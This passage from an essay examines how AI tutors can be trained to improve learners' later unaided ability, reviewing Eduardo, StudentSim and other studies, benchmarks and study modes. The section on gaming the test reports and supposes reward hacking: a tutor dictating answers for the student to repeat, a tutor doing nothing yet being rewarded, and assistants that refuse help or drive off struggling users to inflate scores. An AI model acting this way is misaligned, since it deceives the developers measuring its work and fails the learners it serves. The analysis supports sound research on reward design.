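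| Version | Gain on the new problem | Conversations that handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Training test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, and the student did about equally well (the 95% intervals for the two gains were 0.21 to 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.27). In a further version the tutor's words stayed visible, but 40% of its conversations ran out of space before finishing, so its figures are of little use. Each version was trained only once, and another run might give somewhat different rates.

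This happened because the simulated student improved by about the same amount whether it worked out the solution or copied it. Handing over the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, and training removes only behaviour that lowers the reward.

If a student can do as much afterwards whether the tutor tells or guides them, judging help by later capacity alone gives no reason to prefer guidance. The gate against handover adds a separate belief about good teaching, which the test scores did not support. That belief may well be right for people learning fractions, but a developer who used the same gate for cover letters would forbid finished examples, which people learned from well.

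The gain also compares the student with its own earlier score, not with a similar student who practised alone, so it is not quite a later-capacity effect. Even tutors that gave the solution in 83–93% of conversations produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, and Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from the student's own attempts. If a student would have gained 0.10 by working alone for as long, a tutor with a gain of 0.25 has added only 0.15.

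### More questions, but no independent work

Macina and colleagues also compared their tutors with others on benchmarks that used different judges. In one, a tutor continues a recorded lesson from the middle, and a model trained to recognise good teaching compares the tutor's message with what the human teacher wrote. The largest Eduardo tutor's message was rated better than the teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training and compared with 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

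In TutorMoments, which uses a different simulated student, Eduardo scored 0.96 for scaffolding and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.83. But when the researchers told the models what the benchmark rewarded, Opus rose to 0.98 and overtook Eduardo on pushing students to reason carefully (0.92 against 0.67) and on avoiding too much help (0.97 against 0.86). A developer with a strong model might therefore get as much from good instructions as from this training. Eduardo's advantage is that it costs less to run, because it is a smaller model and does much less hidden reasoning before each message.

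With training, requests for the student to justify something rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's teaching moves, guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%, and explanations fell from 19% to 4%. Some of this shift was inevitable once the gates penalized handing over answers. But the tutor could have used analogies or hints instead, and no part of the reward referred to justification.

The tutor also stopped asking the student to work independently. Each conversation covered one problem and the test came straight afterwards, so a tutor never got credit for giving less help on later problems. Eduardo therefore learned to support the student's own attempt but not to withdraw that support, which is the other half of scaffolding.

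A longer exercise, with several problems and one unaided test at the end, could reward an assistant for withdrawing its help. Training on such an exercise would be harder, because a good result after ten lessons doesn't show which of a hundred messages produced it. Developers could have an AI judge score every message instead, but Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that such frequent scores are easier to game. Judging whole courses is also difficult. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites a benchmark on which reward models and AI judges became much less accurate as interactions got longer.

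### Simulated students and real ones

Eduardo's student is a frozen model, so training never changes it. It "learns" only because its own earlier messages are in front of it when it takes the test, as in an open-notebook exam a minute after the lesson. The student can't forget the method by the next week, and the test doesn't measure whether it would give up, as people did in the online fraction trials. Training a tutor this way gives it no incentive to encourage students, and affirmations stayed at about 2% of Eduardo's moves.

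In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated students more like real ones. They trained models on the records of chess players, people learning to write English, and mathematics students, first using many people's records together and then one person's at a time. For 30 chess players, the simulators predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was given each player's history and told to imitate them.

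The simulators also had to respond to teaching. After reading a tutor's comment on a bad chess move, they switched to the right move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. But Yang and colleagues counted the correct move as success, whatever the real player would have done. A simulator that followed every hint would score 100%, even if it was simulating a player who usually ignores hints. Training a tutor on simulated students who are too easy to teach could leave it unprepared for real students who are stubborn or confused.

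Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to train a chess tutor, and eight competitive players rated the results without knowing which tutor wrote each one.

| Tutor | Free of seriously misleading errors | Quality of guidance, out of 5 | Fit to the student, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 76% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 72% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 91% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

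The comparison does not isolate the effect of using StudentSim, because the StudentSim reward also included a score for describing the board correctly and another for teaching through questions. The reward with GPT-5.4 had neither. These scores closely match two of the raters' measures. The first measure was about factual errors, and for the last one raters imagined a student who likes to learn through questions. The extra scores could have produced most of the advantage on both. On quality of guidance, which neither score closely matches, the lead was about a quarter of a point.

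The raters judged explanations, and no learner played chess with these tutors and then without them, so the study can't show that anyone's game improved. During training, the simulated student retried the same position with the tutor's comment in view. TutorRL's training had the same weakness, which led its tutor to give away answers.

Studies of AI tutors seldom measure what people learned. Adak and colleagues examined 88 of them and found that ten measured learning in people, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or transferred. Many of the 88 were about building parts of a tutor and never claimed to raise learning, but even among the 62 with an explicit teaching strategy, only those ten measured it.

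The most encouraging evidence that an AI can be trained to raise people's later capacity comes from a study by Chung and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to decide which practice problems an AI tutor should set next and how hard they should be. Over five months in high schools, students who got these adaptive sequences did better in an unaided final exam than students who got a fixed sequence. But the training improved the choice of problems, so we can't infer much from it about whether training can also improve what a tutor says when a student is stuck.

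Developers could train an assistant on simulated students and use real learners only for the final test. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors by how much people improved on questions from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and included groups with a human tutor and with no tutor. Students of one AI tutor improved about as much as students of an expert human tutor, at roughly 1/900 of the cost per point gained. A developer could use a similar trial, with a delayed test added, to choose among ten trained versions of an assistant.

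### Planning beyond the next answer

An assistant that looks further ahead will sometimes keep quiet, possibly for reasons unrelated to the user's skill. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) simulated a user who makes 100 decisions, some familiar and some not. Without help, the user gets all of the familiar decisions right and 30% of the unfamiliar ones. The assistant is always right, but it can't observe whether the user is still paying attention.

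In the simulation, each piece of needless advice cuts the user's chance of following the next one by 30%. After three such pieces, a user who began by following all advice follows only about a third of it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). An assistant that planned ahead learned to stay silent on familiar decisions, and its user got 91% right, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none.

The simulated user never learns, so after a thousand unfamiliar decisions it would still get 30% of them right on its own. The assistant holds back so that the user will listen next time, which raises assisted performance over a longer period but does not improve the user's ability to decide alone. Steyvers and Mayer had not yet tested the model on people.

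Adding learning to such a model would not be enough to change this, even if the assistant looked further ahead. Its plan would also have to include times when it is unavailable. Suppose the office worker matches the rows correctly 30% of the time, and the assistant's comments after each attempt add ten percentage points until she always gets it right. Over 20 Mondays, letting her do the step produces about 17 correct reports. If the assistant is available every week and does the step itself, all 20 are correct, so an assistant that plans perfectly will never let her practise. If it becomes unavailable after ten weeks, doing the step for her until then produces only 13.

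Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did include unaided work, and they trained on people. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, such as an inactive cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each question, the system could show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button for requesting help, or nothing. It learned which to show from the records of 142 people, using the reward

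reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help

Setting λ to 0 trains the assistant for accuracy now, and setting it to 1 trains it for later learning. A value of 0.5 counts both equally, as does a weight w of 1 in the formula A + wC.

Two experiments tested the results, the first on 316 people and the second on 964 more. Training for accuracy worked both times. Training for learning did not reliably leave people better at the task than showing everyone a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, it beat training for accuracy only among people who don't especially enjoy thinking hard, and that difference didn't appear in the second.

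The combined version did about as well as each specialised version on that version's own goal. This is weak evidence of a successful compromise, because the version trained for learning had not taught people more than ordinary help did.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the signal was weak and that none of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much. Better training can't fix the second problem, because a system that chooses among four kinds of help can do no better than the best of them. Participants who enjoy thinking felt they had learned more from the accuracy-trained and combined versions than from the one trained for learning. Their test scores did not reliably differ, so a developer relying on these impressions would have dropped the learning version for the wrong reason.

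### How an assistant could game the test

When a reward only stands in for later capacity, an assistant may learn to earn it without raising that capacity. Macina and colleagues found two such shortcuts while developing Eduardo. In some conversations, the tutor stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer remained in the student's messages when the program hid the tutor's. In others, the tutor contributed nothing and was rewarded for what the student worked out alone. The researchers' correctness gate now rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates the answer or does no teaching, and they read transcripts to look for other shortcuts.

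Teaching to the test would be harder to notice. Eduardo's second problem always needs the same method as the first, so a tutor could do well by drilling the steps. The student might then solve garden problems of any size but be unable to find two numbers that differ by 3 and multiply to 40.

An assistant could also score well by refusing to help, even if developers don't reward a small withdrawal gap. Under the formula A + wC, an assistant that refuses everyone scores zero if the developer compares its users with people who had no help. But if the developer compares them with users of a rival assistant that lowers later capacity by one point, the assistant scores +1 on C, although nobody has learned anything.

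An assistant could also raise its average by driving away users who aren't improving. Suppose half of 100 users improve by 20 points and the rest don't improve, for an average of 10. If the assistant is so tedious that 40 of those who aren't improving leave, the average among the remaining 60 rises to almost 17. Counting everyone who started prevents this. Normalised gain would similarly reward an assistant for choosing students who were already nearly perfect, because moving someone from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as moving someone from 0.40 to 0.70. Eduardo's tutor can't choose its students, and its designers also removed test problems that the student already solved more than 75% of the time.

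An assistant might also make people more willing to keep trying without making them more skilled. Suppose a student answers six questions out of ten correctly and skips four. After a month of praise, she tries all ten and gets the same six right. If the assistant is rewarded for reducing the number of skipped questions, its reward rises sharply. Trying more questions may help a student who used to give up too early, but a trainee doctor who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate is more dangerous. In medicine, developers should therefore also check whether people know when they are likely to be wrong.

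### A weight that depends on the goal

Most people who ask for a spreadsheet formula don't want this training to affect the answer, so a developer could let w depend on what the user is trying to do. In the earlier invented example, the finished script scored 10 on A and −1 on C, and the guided answer scored 6 on A and +2 on C. For a user who only needs the report, w could be 0, and the finished script scores higher, 10 to 6. For a user who wants to learn, w could be 3, and the guided answer scores higher, 12 to 7. If training requests include the user's goal, one model can learn to give both kinds of answer.

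The assistant often won't know whether the user wants to learn. With these numbers, guidance is the better guess if the chance that she does is above 44%, since 3 × 0.44 is about 4/3, where the two answers tie. Asking her would take a few seconds and might be better than guessing.

The assistant shouldn't decide whether a user's goal is to learn or only to get the answer when that goal determines how it is rewarded. It might learn to class slow learners as users who only want the answer, and their poor results would then stop counting. The user could state the goal before the assistant replies, or a school could set it for its pupils. A hospital could also set the minimum that a doctor's role requires her to be able to do alone, whatever she asks for. The developer would have to test for that minimum separately, because a good average could hide a failure to meet it.

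### Study modes

OpenAI's Study Mode, Anthropic's Learning Mode and Google's Guided Learning already offer a simple switch between goals. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes all three as relying on prompt engineering, or written instructions to the model, although Google's also uses LearnLM.

Perczel and colleagues tried each mode by hand dozens of times. They report that the modes often gave away answers and fell back on multiple-choice questions, and tended to rephrase a problem when a student was confused instead of finding out why. These were informal tests of 2025 models. Perczel and Chow work for Polygence, a tutoring company that was developing its own model from recordings of its lessons, so they had a commercial interest in finding that instructions weren't enough. The TutorMoments results suggest that instructions now achieve much more, at least in how a tutor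 behaves in simulated lessons.

The paper's own model, TeachLM, roughly doubled how much its simulated students talked. That may be a good sign, but a student can talk more and still be unable to set up the equation for the garden problem.

According to Perczel and colleagues, Google's LearnLM team found it "prohibitively difficult" to define how an ideal AI tutor should behave, and trained the model to follow instructions from teachers and developers instead of teaching it one fixed style of tutoring. A teacher can therefore ask for hints in one lesson and worked examples in the next, but she has to find out which helps her pupils more.

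Even a mode that teaches well helps only if students use it. Adak and colleagues cite a study of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in which long-term access didn't automatically lead to substantial tutoring conversations.
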